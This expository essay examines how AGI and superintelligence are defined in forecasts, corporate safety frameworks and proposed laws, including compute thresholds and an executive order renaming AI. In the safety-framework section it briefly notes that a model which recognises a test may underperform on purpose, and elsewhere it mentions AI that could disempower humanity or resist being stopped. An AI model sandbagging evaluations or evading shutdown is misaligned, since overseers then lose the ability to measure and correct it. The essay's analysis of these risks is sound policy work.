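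The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the 2023 date for tasks only by coincidence. The 2023 definition includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the newer one excludes physical work and allows machines to cost more. The experts gave the newer event a later date even though it is easier in those respects and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. They are a different group from the 2023 forecasters, and they had to allow time for a majority of the panel to be convinced. The announcement sets the threshold at the 90th percentile, but a footnote refers to "top human performance".

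Few surveys ask about AI beyond human level. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think getting from one to the other could take months.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid progress. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Many readers mistook 2027 for the date by which AGI was more likely than not.

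The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term "AGI" in favour of narrower milestones. The definitions below come from its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match an AI company's coders if all were as good as the best, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous | About the end of 2031 (December 2025) |
| Automated Coder | Replace the company's entire coding staff | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 (August 2026) |
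| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all the human researchers too, with judgement as good as the best one's | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| ASI | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | 60% chance within three years of Automated Coder (Eli Lifland, December 2025) |

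Automated Coder replaced superhuman coder as the main coding milestone. It is easier to reach because the AI only has to do the staff's work, without meeting the older definition's requirements for speed and number of copies. Anyone comparing the group's first coding forecasts with its latest ones has to allow for this change.

The definition of ASI contains an exact rule for the margin. To apply it, the group imagines an unlimited supply of people like the existing professionals, finds where the AI would rank among them, and converts the rank into standard deviations, *s*. The AI qualifies when

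s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

The median is at zero, so the AI must be three times as far above it as the best human. If the best researcher is one in a thousand, she is 3.1 standard deviations above the median and the AI has to reach 9.3. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, and roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

Using ranks avoids the trouble with Chalmers's comparison to a mouse, because ranks stay the same on any scale. But the standard depends on how many people do the job. The best of 100 people is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10,000 is about 3.7, so an AI would have to be far better to match the best person in a larger profession. For ASI the group therefore imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American university admission test, had trained for the job. The rule is precise, but nobody can check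 it directly, since there aren't 10²⁰ researchers to rank an AI against.

Forecasters who share a definition of a milestone still disagree about when it will arrive. The August medians in the table come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). All three forecasters use the same model, yet their medians for Automated Coder span more than two years. The dates by which they give a 90% chance differ much more. Kokotajlo's is April 2030, and Lifland's is October 2070.

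New evidence can move these dates quickly without any change of definition. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecast changed mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In their models, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. METR's estimate is rough, though, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

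The contrast between the TED-AI forecast and the expert panel's is the clearest sign of a real disagreement. TED-AI is the harder milestone, because it has to match the top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. Yet TED-AI gets a 35–65% chance before 2028, and the panel's median for AGI is around mid-century. The panel's conditions about price, public sale and majority agreement might explain a few years of the gap. The rest must come from different expectations about progress, especially about how much AI will speed up AI research.

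### Metaculus and "Minimal AGI"

The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by lists of tests. Its question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a conversation test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question on "general AI" requires a harder, two-hour conversation test with images and sound, high scores on exam questions and programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions. As of February, the site forecast February 2028 for the first and July 2033 for the second, according to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal newsletter. A reader who doesn't know which question a forecast refers to could therefore misjudge the date by more than five years.

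On another Metaculus question, forecasters predict how long after AGI the first superintelligence will appear. A system qualifies if it can match the best person in the relevant field at any task people can do, or if it can design other systems that can. It doesn't have to be better than the best humans, so this definition is closer to TED-AI than to the AI Futures Project's ASI.

Forecasters sometimes predict a different event from the one a question specifies. In 2018, answering a Metaculus question, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would reach parity with humans by 2040. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that he had something like TED-AI in mind, although the question might resolve before TED-AI arrives.

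Shane Legg, who helped to devise the Legg-Hutter score and co-founded DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This is consistent with the 50% chance by 2028 that he had given human-level AGI since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. His 65% is at the top of Lifland and colleagues' range for TED-AI by the same date, but he is the more cautious forecaster because Minimal AGI is measured against a typical person and TED-AI against the top expert in every field.

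### From a difference in difficulty to a difference in dates

A simple calculation shows how far a stricter definition might move a forecast. Genewein and colleagues get their tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three estimates: computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down. If one definition of superintelligence requires F times as much effective compute as another, and growth is g-fold a year, the gap between the two dates is

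years = log F / log g

Suppose F is 1,000. The table shows the gap under different assumptions about what happens once a system meets the easier definition.

| Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|
| Effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year | 3 years |
| Spending on hardware stops growing, so growth falls to 4.5-fold a year | 4.6 years |
| Overall progress is 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate for November 2026 | 1.8 years |
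| AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress only, so growth is about 100-fold a year | 1.5 years |
| AI triples the overall pace, which then doubles after each tenfold gain | 7 months |

In the last row, the first tenfold gain takes four months instead of twelve, the second takes two, and the third takes one. The choice of definition matters little to people who expect this kind of acceleration, because a system would meet the second definition soon after the first. It matters much more to people who expect hardware spending to level off.

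The factor of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any pair of definitions. The calculation also assumes that more effective compute improves every ability a definition requires, which may not be true of a machine with a jagged profile. Genewein and colleagues warn that each growth rate is uncertain, and that progress would be slow if each gain in ability needed a much larger increase in compute than the last. They expect obstacles to stop any runaway acceleration eventually, but they don't know when.

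The same formula makes the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey look strange. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, automating all occupations would take 10⁶⁹ times as much of it as automating all tasks. Growth couldn't continue at that rate for 69 years, but no plausible difference in difficulty comes anywhere near that factor. Respondents must have been influenced by the wording or been thinking of something other than technical difficulty, such as how long an economy takes to change.

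Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. For example, American factories became more productive two to four decades after they switched to electricity. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The lag may be shorter for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

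### Events that a forecaster can check

People who ask when superintelligence will arrive usually want to know when machines could do nearly all valuable work, or when people might lose control of them. Neither event has an agreed test, so forecasters who want a clear result have to ask about something narrower. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the dates on forecasting sites too early, because narrower targets are easier to meet. But a narrower target isn't always easier. A system that could do every office job but had no way to handle a model car would fail Metaculus's test for general AI.

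Narrow questions let us find out who was wrong. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. When the same survey asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

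A good record on narrow questions doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the broad event. The expert panel avoids narrow questions by letting its members vote on whether AGI exists. This keeps the broad meaning, but the answer depends on who is on the panel and how readily they change their minds. The AI Futures Project instead uses imaginary tests. For instance, a TED-AI is a system that could automate 95% of American remote jobs if given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Nobody will run that test, but it is specific enough for two people to discover that they mean different things.

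The group then tries to tie its milestones to measured quantities such as coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Even a large error in the threshold changes this date little, because the trend is a steep exponential. Raising the threshold to 32, the figure in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months.

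The current level of uplift is harder to determine. An April survey of Anthropic staff gave a figure of about 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its own figures too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

METR's other measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. It produces clear results quickly. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

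But Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear what horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would. Tasks that take people months are also very expensive to design and time, and Kokotajlo worries that this will force METR to give up the measurements by 2027, about when his own forecasts suggest they would be needed most.

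## How the choice of definition changes safety plans and laws

A forecaster who defines superintelligence badly will predict the date of the wrong event, but a legislature that does so can send someone to prison for building a harmless program or leave a dangerous one legal. A legal definition must let developers determine whether a training run is legal before they start it. It must also be hard to evade, since a company with billions of dollars at stake will look for a design just outside it. And it should cover dangerous systems without restricting harmless ones.

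These requirements conflict, as they do in traffic law. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is easy to check, but it applies to a careful driver doing 75 on an empty road and not to a reckless one doing 60 in fog. A law against dangerous driving covers the right people, but a court can only decide afterwards what was dangerous. Many countries use both. Proposals to restrict advanced AI also range from a numerical limit to a broad description, and the best-known ones that use the word "superintelligence" rely on broad descriptions.

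### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people have since signed it.

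A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean every person individually or humanity working together, and an AI that designs aircraft better than any single engineer may still do it worse than the whole aircraft industry. "Significantly" sets no measurable margin. A company could also keep its system outside the definition by leaving it weak at enough tasks. A model that was far better than anyone at hacking, persuasion and AI research, but could barely draw, compose music or write fiction, wouldn't meet the definition. The prohibition wouldn't apply to it, even though most of the signatories would probably fear it.

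Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction. He said it wasn't a ban in the usual sense.

Ball's objection would be enough to reject a statute, but it is less serious for a petition. Bannon and Bengio would probably disagree about how to enforce a ban, and loose wording let them both sign. It also means that two signatories may have agreed to different things. One may have wanted to stop companies from building an AI that programs better than any human, and another only to stop them from building one that could outwit everybody at once.

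### The Sanders-Casar bill

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligent AI. A law needs a more precise definition than a petition does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's one-page summary of the American bill, defines artificial superintelligence as any system that satisfies either of two clauses.

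The human-level clause covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The disempowerment clause covers AI that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The human-level clause requires no margin, because a system only has to match people. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with a typical person or an expert, or what tools that person may use. A machine that only matched a typical human would be at best an AGI under most of the definitions discussed so far.

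The threshold may be even lower, because "a broad range" needn't mean most tasks. Suppose an agency lists 1,000 cognitive tasks and finds that a model does as well as a typical adult on 400 of them, from translating contracts to explaining tax law. The model would not qualify as AGI, which requires most tasks, but few people would deny that those 400 cover a broad range. Current models outperform typical people at programming, advanced mathematics and probably forecasting, so a prosecutor could argue that the clause already covers them. A company's lawyers would reply that "human" performance means that of a competent professional, and would point to the office work that the same models do badly. A judge could not settle the argument from the summary.

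The bill would create a cabinet-level agency whose tasks would include supervising the destruction of artificial superintelligence. If the prosecutor's reading of the definition prevailed, that could include models that people use every day. A person who tried to evade the ban could receive up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves it.

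Sanders and Casar compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and there is no similar measurement for performance on a broad range of cognitive tasks. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to know what it forbids. The new agency could solve much of the problem by publishing a list of tasks and a passing score for each, though the agency, rather than Congress, would then choose the definition.

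The words about easy modification make the ban harder to evade. Without them, a developer could sell a model that lacked one component, such as the software for operating a computer, and let customers install it. But "easily" also needs a limit, because some improvements might take one programmer a weekend and a thousand dollars, while others might take a skilled team six months.

The disempowerment clause is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and to the idea of overwhelming superintelligence. It doesn't have to specify whom to compare the AI with, or on which tasks. But nobody can safely test whether an AI meets it, and the result would depend on how well people have prepared their defences. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than disempowering humanity, and a program that wrote very persuasive false news stories might be able to do it.

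The ban applies to any system that meets either clause, so the human-level clause accounts for most of the systems it covers. The disempowerment clause adds only systems that are dangerous without being broadly capable, such as a program that can only break into power stations. If Congress deleted the human-level clause, the ban would cover far fewer systems, and its supporters would have good reason to fear nearly all of them.

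The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the agency was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. The summary describes no condition that would end the ban, which Sanders and Casar would apply to machines that merely match people. The *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes a prohibition that could be lifted, even though it covers more capable machines, those that significantly outperform everybody.

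There is still a good argument for a low bar. A ban that takes effect only when a machine can outwit humanity comes too late, because the machine may be able to resist it and regulators need time to notice a violation, prove it and act. The time they would have depends on how quickly human-level AI would lead to something much stronger. In the earlier calculation, the gap was three years at the present rate of growth, but only seven months if AI accelerated its own development. The human-level clause leaves barely enough time if the gap is seven months, but someone who expects machines to stay near human level for decades will think it bans a generation of useful software to prevent a distant danger.

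If both laws passed, a developer that works in both Britain and America would have to obey the stricter one. A narrower British definition would therefore do little to protect an American company from the human-level clause.

### An executive order renames AI

While legislators were trying to ban superintelligence, the US government began using the word for AI of every kind. In September 2026, President Trump proposed the change in a speech to the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that "super" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

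On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The copy he posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

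According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) objects that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The order itself makes a different argument, according to Inquisitr's *Trump says SEC's Paul Atkins will make 'Super Intelligence' mandatory* (2026), which is that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This may be true, but technologies can exceed what people expected in the 1950s without surpassing humans.

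The order changes the name and keeps the existing legal definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that "super intelligence" currently covers exactly the systems that federal law already calls AI. The statute, published on govinfo, describes a "machine-based system" that can pursue objectives set by humans by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter qualifies because people set it the objective of removing junk mail and it predicts which messages are junk. A program that suggests films also qualifies. The official definition doesn't require a system to outperform anyone, so it has no comparator, task range or margin.

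Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit a proposed statutory definition of super intelligence, along with possible changes to the laws that mention AI. Inquisitr's account of the order, published on the day of the deadline, mentions no proposal. Kratsios had to submit the proposal but not necessarily publish it, so an unpublished draft may exist.

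He could keep the present definition under the new name, which would make spam filters and film recommendations super intelligence under federal law. Or he could reserve the term for unusually capable systems, but agencies would then have to stop using it for most of the software they now apply it to. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the proposal to build on themes from Kratsios's September speech to the UN Security Council, such as economic growth, scientific discovery and American competitiveness. A definition built on those themes wouldn't need a high threshold, because ordinary AI contributes to all of them.

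### Two official meanings of one word

The new name has spread quickly inside the government. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, which also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Wiley reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, is changing its communications to include the term. Inquisitr found that most people and companies outside the government still say "AI".

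Calling AI "super intelligence" is a problem because the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) notes that the term described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across a broad range of tasks.

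The new term would have little direct effect on the Sanders-Casar bill, because courts apply the definition in a law, whatever agencies call the same thing in press releases. But the bill's definition begins with "an artificial intelligence system". If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law, the bill would forbid super intelligence that is also artificial superintelligence, and officials explaining the bill would first have to distinguish the two.

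Differing definitions could do more harm in international talks. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek agreements that prevent anyone in the world from developing superintelligence. In his Security Council speech, Kratsios promoted American SI technology and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. The two sides disagree about regulation, but the technology Kratsios wants to sell is mostly software that Sanders and Casar would leave legal, at least if courts read their human-level clause narrowly. A foreign diplomat who read both positions could wrongly conclude that Americans disagree about whether to ban or export the same thing.

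The confusion can most easily do harm in public debate. A voter who hears the president call every chatbot "super intelligence" may assume that a ban on superintelligence would take away the chatbot. Opponents of a ban could encourage this mistake, and supporters would have to spend time correcting it. Warnings that superintelligence could destroy humanity may also sound silly if the government says that "super intelligence" is already here and helps to sort the post.

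Company filings raise a further problem. On 28 November, Trump wrote that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. Atkins had already used the term earlier that month, when he described the rise of super intelligence as an opportunity to make markets more efficient (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*). According to Inquisitr, the SEC could try to change its rules, which would require public comment and might end in court. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC could also argue that companies mislead investors by using other words, or open inquiries into companies that don't adopt the term.

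Requiring every company to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" would make filings less informative. A bank with a fraud detector would describe its work in the same words as a laboratory trying to build Good's ultraintelligent machine. Investors rely on such statements, which is why the SEC fined two investment firms in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI. Dickey expects organisations to need two vocabularies, since state laws, contracts and their own policies still refer to AI. Anyone discussing machines that far exceed humans may need a separate term for them.

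### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Companies had loosened the meaning before the government did. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta would give everyone a personal version to help them reach their goals, be better friends and become the people they wanted to be. He contrasted this with companies that would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. He explained who would control the technology and what it would be for, but not how capable it would have to be, so a very good assistant that planned holidays and remembered birthdays could fit his description.

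Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed *Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. He means very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to focus on particular domains. One of his examples is medical superintelligence. Microsoft had tested a diagnostic system on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and reported that it solved about 85% of them, while a group of experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks or AI they could normally use. Even if the system won a fairer comparison, it would be superhuman only at diagnosis, which falls short of both Bostrom's definitions and DeepMind's.

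Suleyman wants the benefits of superhuman ability without the broad independence that worries critics. In this he resembles Drexler, who recommends services with bounded tasks. But the adjectives "humanist" and "personal" describe intentions, so they would matter legally only if a law defined them by something an inspector could check, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer or keep working after its owner tells it to stop.

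A law that relied on companies' own labels would therefore wrongly cover Meta's birthday assistant and miss a dangerous system whose developer called it a research tool.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Several AI companies have written safety frameworks that avoid the word "superintelligence" by listing particular dangers. The companies start from a harm, such as a biological attack, and work out what help an attacker would need from a model. They then design tests for whether a model can give that help, and decide which safeguards must be in place before they release a model that can or, in some cases, before they develop it further.

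The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "high" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. One sign of the "critical" level for self-improvement is that AI produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Both thresholds use a fixed year as the baseline, as DeepMind does with the technology of 2010.

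The tests are harder to carry out than the definitions suggest. Suppose 60 novices try to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, 30 with the model and 30 with only older tools. Six succeed with the model and three without it, so the success rate is twice as high with the model. A gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur about 24% of the time even if the model made no difference. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but recruiting hundreds of suitable novices takes time and money, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime.

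A company has to decide what to do when a test result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with such weapons, though it hadn't established that it had. Adding protections when a company can't rule out a dangerous ability is sensible in a safety plan, but the same rule would be troubling in a criminal law, because a developer could go to prison for failing to prove that a model lacked an ability.

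Capability thresholds are best at covering dangerous abilities and leaving out the rest. A model could translate novels better than anyone alive without approaching any of these thresholds, whereas under the Sanders-Casar bill that skill would count towards a broad range of tasks. However, a developer can only estimate a model's abilities before training it, and a model that recognises a test may perform badly on purpose. A list of thresholds also leaves out any danger its writers didn't foresee. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, and the company that wants to release a model often writes the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

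### Limits on training compute

A government that wants to know in advance whether a training run is legal can count operations instead, meaning the additions and multiplications that computers carry out during training. For an ordinary language model, a rough estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the units of data it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

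| Rule | Threshold for training | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 10²⁴ operations | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The model counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | The developer reports to the government |

The model in the example would be illegal under MIRI's treaty but would fall below the other two thresholds. The American order, Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), only required reporting, so it could ignore all but the very largest models. MIRI's treaty is a prohibition that has to work the first time, so it needs a wider safety margin and therefore a lower threshold.

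MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which closely resembles the disempowerment clause. But inspectors would never have to apply this definition, because the draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build a superintelligence. Enforcement therefore depends on counting operations.

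Other provisions make the limit harder to evade. Further training of an existing model may use only 10²³ operations, so nobody could keep improving a powerful model in large steps. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 of these chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone could still secretly link several small clusters, but they would have to hide far more hardware to finish in a few months.

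The main weakness of counting operations is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations. The threshold in the 2023 order would not cover a leading model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

MIRI's threshold is a hundred times lower, so it would cover many models that the American one wouldn't, but more efficient algorithms would erode that margin. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in just over four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. After four years of threefold gains, a developer could now match it with about 2.5 × 10²³, a quarter of what MIRI's treaty would allow.

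MIRI anticipated this, so its draft would let an international body lower the thresholds and would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, because a better algorithm can fit on a few sheets of paper and its inventor may be working on something harmless. But without that restriction, developers could train stronger models every year within the limit on operations.

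The European law addresses the same weakness less forcefully. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that it doesn't, and regulators can add a smaller model if its abilities justify it. The law measures those capabilities against the most advanced AI models rather than against people, so the standard changes as the technology advances, and regulators don't have to decide whether any machine is more intelligent than a human. This works for deciding which companies must test their models and report the results, but it wouldn't work for a ban on superintelligence, because there will always be a most advanced model, even if it is harmless.
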